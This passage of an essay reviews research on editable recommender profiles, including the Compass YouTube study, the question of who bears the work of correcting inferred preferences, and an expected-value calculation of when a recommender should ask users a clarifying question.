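It is less clear whether the extra work helped. Jin and colleagues conclude that people without controls accepted the fewest songs, but in their statistical model each of the first two controls, used alone, was associated with lower acceptance. Participants also had to spend at least ten minutes on the task, which is longer than many listeners would choose to.

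### Ten days with Compass

A single-session study can't measure the work of keeping a profile current. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, followed 15 people for ten days as they watched YouTube Shorts in up to five half-hour sessions. Participants could write preferences, such as seeing more cooking videos or avoiding pranks, and software adjusted the feed to match.

The software, called Compass, also showed eight of the participants questions in the feed, such as whether a video fitted a preference they had written, and used their answers to revise its description of that preference. The other seven had to open a separate page to change a preference or have the software adjust the feed again.

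Both groups were willing to write preferences. Users with Compass created 80 and users without it created 74, or about ten per person. The Compass users then made 92 refinements, an average of 11.5 each, while the other group made one in total.

The design partly explains that gap. In 76 of the 92 refinements, people marked a video as a good or bad example of a preference, which the comparison version doesn't seem to have allowed. Without those, the count is 16 to one. Even the Compass users edited the wording of their preferences by hand only ten times. People seem willing to write down their preferences once but rarely edit them afterward.

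Compass showed users 506 prompts, about 14 per session. Users swiped past 72% of them and gave a usable answer to 16%, though two-thirds of the prompts were small indicators that were easy to overlook. Users answered 34% of the prompts about videos for which Compass had low confidence, but only 9% of those about videos for which it had high confidence. People may be more willing to help when the software shows that its confidence is low, but the low-confidence prompts were also more prominent.

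Compass did most of the upkeep itself. When too few videos matched a preference, it searched for suitable ones and simulated watching and liking them, so that YouTube would recommend more. By the researchers' automatic measure, 49% of the videos that Compass users watched matched something they had asked to see more of, compared with 20% in the other group. People in the other group could start the same process with a button, but they used it fewer than two times on average, and one forgot the software existed.

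Usability ratings were almost the same in both groups, so the prompts don't seem to have hurt usability. But the researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and paid them $80 each, and most were aged 18 to 24. Busier or older people might have found 14 prompts in half an hour too many.

### Which users benefit

People differ in how much control they want. *Each to His Own* (Knijnenburg, Reijmer and Willemsen, 2011) compared five ways of using a recommender that suggested energy-saving measures based on the measures' attributes. Different types of users preferred different methods. The researchers also considered users' knowledge of the subject, trust in others and persistence. Few of the studies here concern attributes rather than topics, so this one may be a better guide to how people would handle a weight on cost.

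In the music experiment, people who knew more about music thought the recommendations were better, which led them to accept more songs, but they also found it harder to choose, which had the opposite effect. Their knowledge didn't significantly change their cognitive load. Visual memory had no detectable effect on load or acceptance, so these controls may not demand an unusually good memory.

Popowski and colleagues found that the interview helped most when people had specific preferences that they had left out of their first description. Some people with broader tastes disliked the result. They had answered questions they didn't care much about, and the software then filtered out posts they would have enjoyed.

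The recommendations people start with also matter. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026), 102 people used a news recommender. Half could only vote articles up or down, while the other half had more control and could see what the system had inferred about their political and topical interests. The groups differed most among people who began with moderately varied news, where those who could only vote steered towards a narrower selection than those with more control.

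### Whose job it is to fix the errors

One objection to editable profiles is that they make users responsible for fixing the company's mistakes. People who lack the time or skill to correct their profiles will be left with the errors, and the company can say they could have changed the settings.

Some of the people Jhaver and colleagues interviewed didn't want the work of setting up filters for offensive posts. One said she used social media to relax at lunch and didn't want to do design work for free. Another was too tired after work to click through options. Two pointed out that children and people with few technical skills may be unable to set up filters. The researchers conclude that companies need sensible defaults, and warn that leaving everything to users could widen the digital divide.

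Many of the same participants were still willing to spend time on the settings because they didn't think one policy could suit everyone. One participant didn't want a distant team of mostly white men deciding what an Indian boy would see.

Offensive posts are also a special case, because a company can remove the worst of them for everybody. A company cannot use a default to determine whether a particular traveller would pay $100 to avoid changing planes. It therefore seems fair to ask users about preferences that only they can settle, but not to rely on them to find duplicate entries or entries that their history doesn't support.

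Defenders of editable profiles can reply that correction is optional. Someone who ignores the profile is no worse off than before, and removing the editor would leave the errors in place.

The evidence supports part of this reply, because people already work around bad inferences when they have no good way to correct them. Of the 19 people interviewed by Wu and colleagues, nine deliberately liked or watched things to "train" their feeds, and four avoided interacting with posts so as not to leave traces. Twelve participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer suited them. One watched a couple of videos about OpenAI, then saw so much AI content that they stayed away from the app until it subsided. A tool for editing inferred preferences could replace some of this work with quicker corrections.

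But the reply depends on the company ignoring unanswered prompts. In Compass, 35 of the 104 prompts about uncertain videos got a usable answer, and 16 of those answers were negative. If the people who swiped past 67 others would have answered in the same proportions, software that counted a swipe as agreement would have been wrong in about 31 cases. People who swipe may well have different opinions from those who answer, but a swipe clearly doesn't mean that they agree.

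The reply also fails if the company puts less work into its inferences because users can fix them. Only 12% of users edited their summaries in the MovieLens trial, so most people would be left with the worse inferences. Some users may also have more to correct from the start. TalkTuner's panel, for example, was wrong more often about women than about men.

None of these studies tested whether people with more time or education gain more from correcting an inferred profile. A company could check for this problem by tracking recommendation quality separately for people who never edit their profiles. If their recommendations get worse after the company introduces the editing tool, the company has shifted work onto its users.

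### When a question is worth asking

A system can spare people some effort by asking only when the answer is likely to improve its recommendation. For example, the assistant choosing among three laptops might estimate a 70% chance that the user's weight on cost is 0.6 and a 30% chance that it is 0.2. Laptop A is best if the weight is 0.6, with a total score of 0.71, but if the weight is 0.2, A scores only 0.52 and laptop C is best with 0.76.

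Without asking, the assistant should recommend A, which has the highest expected value:

0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.52 = 0.653

If it asks and gets a correct answer, it can recommend A in the first case and C in the second:

0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.76 = 0.725

Asking is therefore worth up to 0.072. A quicker way to get this figure is to multiply the chance that A is the wrong choice by the improvement from switching to C, or 0.3 × 0.24. If the chance of a 0.2 weight is only 5%, asking is worth 0.05 × 0.24 = 0.012.

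The assistant should ask if this value outweighs the user's effort in answering. If that effort is as unwelcome as a drop of 0.02 in the laptop's total, the assistant should ask in the first case but not in the second, and the break-even point is a chance of about 8%. A question is worth most when the two weights are equally likely. The assistant's best recommendation without asking is then B or C, each with an expected value of 0.645. A correct answer raises that to 0.735, a gain of 0.09.

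People don't always answer correctly, though. Popowski and colleagues saw participants answer questions they had no strong feelings about, and often copy the interviewer's suggestions. The table shows what happens if users answer correctly 80% of the time and the assistant always follows their answers.

| Expected value of the recommendation | 30% chance the weight is 0.2 | 5% chance the weight is 0.2 |
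|---|---|---|
| Recommend A without asking | 0.653 | 0.701 |
| Ask, with answers always right | 0.725 | 0.713 |
| Ask, with answers right 80% of the time | 0.685 | 0.676 |

In the first case, unreliable answers cut the value of asking from 0.072 to about 0.032. In the second, asking makes the recommendation worse by about 0.025, because most of the answers that contradict the profile are mistakes. The assistant would do better not to ask in the second case. Ignoring the contradictory answers would also avoid the loss, but it would waste the user's time and teach them that their corrections don't count. A "not sure" button would also help by giving people an alternative to guessing.

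Many people won't answer. If only a third do, as with the uncertain videos in Compass, a question worth 0.072 when answered correctly is worth about 0.024 each time it appears, and it still interrupts everyone who sees it.

These figures are a rough guide, because they assume that a point on the total is worth the same to a thrifty shopper as to one who cares little about cost. Converting the points into dollars on the $500 to $1,500 price scale changes the best recommendation without asking to C when the chance of the lower weight is 30%, and a correct answer is then worth $210. When the chance is 5%, the best recommendation is still A, and a correct answer is worth $60. The question is worth more at 30% than at 5% in either unit, but the choice of unit can change what the assistant should recommend when it doesn't ask.

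The calculation also covers only one purchase. If the assistant will use the same weight for ten similar decisions, a correct answer could be worth about ten times as much, as long as the preference doesn't change in the meantime. It may therefore be reasonable to ask a regular traveller about cost, but not somebody buying one laptop.

### Ways to save effort

| Measure | Effort it saves | What it costs |
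|---|---|---|
| Show fewer entries | Reading and judging | Errors in the hidden entries stay |
| Ask only when the answer could change the top choice | Judging and editing | The profile can stay wrong until a later choice exposes the error |
| Offer one-step undo | Worrying about an edit, and repairing a bad one | The system has to reverse the edit's later effects too |
| Let old entries expire | Keeping the profile current | Some entries disappear while they are still true |
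| Allow temporary edits | Changing an entry back later | People have to repeat an edit they wanted to keep |

If a profile has 18 entries and two are wrong, six entries chosen at random would include less than one error on average. A real display would probably include even fewer errors, because systems usually show the entries with the strongest evidence. Showing fewer entries therefore works best if people can still open the full list.

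Asking only questions that could change the top choice works well for a single decision. If the weight on cost is almost certainly between 0.5 and 0.7, laptop A ranks first throughout that range, so the assistant doesn't need to ask. But if the true weight is 0.5 and the profile has 0.7, the error could lead to a wrong recommendation when the shop's stock changes. The assistant therefore shouldn't treat an entry as confirmed just because it never needed to ask about it.

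Undo makes it safer to experiment, which matters because people often can't predict what an edit will do. Undo can easily restore the old wording, but the old recommendations are harder to recover. If someone suppresses football for a month and then changes their mind, the system has a month of history without football and may infer that they have lost interest. An undo should restore the evidence from before the edit and ignore the gap.

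Expiry suits inferred entries better than users' own edits. Guo and colleagues keep those edits so that users don't have to repeat a correction. But inferred entries can be seasonal. If someone looks at ski resorts every January, the system shouldn't delete that interest in June. It could hide the entry and restore it when the searches resume.

Temporary edits suit priorities particularly well, because a traveller may care about cost on holiday but not when an employer is paying. Participants in the Compass study could pause a preference and resume it later, but they used this option only seven times. Asking "just this once, or always?" after every edit would give users another question to answer. A booking site could instead apply changes made above a list of hotels to that search only, and keep changes made on the profile page. Users who wanted to keep a change made above the list would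 then have to save it, so the site should put a "use this next time" button beside the control.
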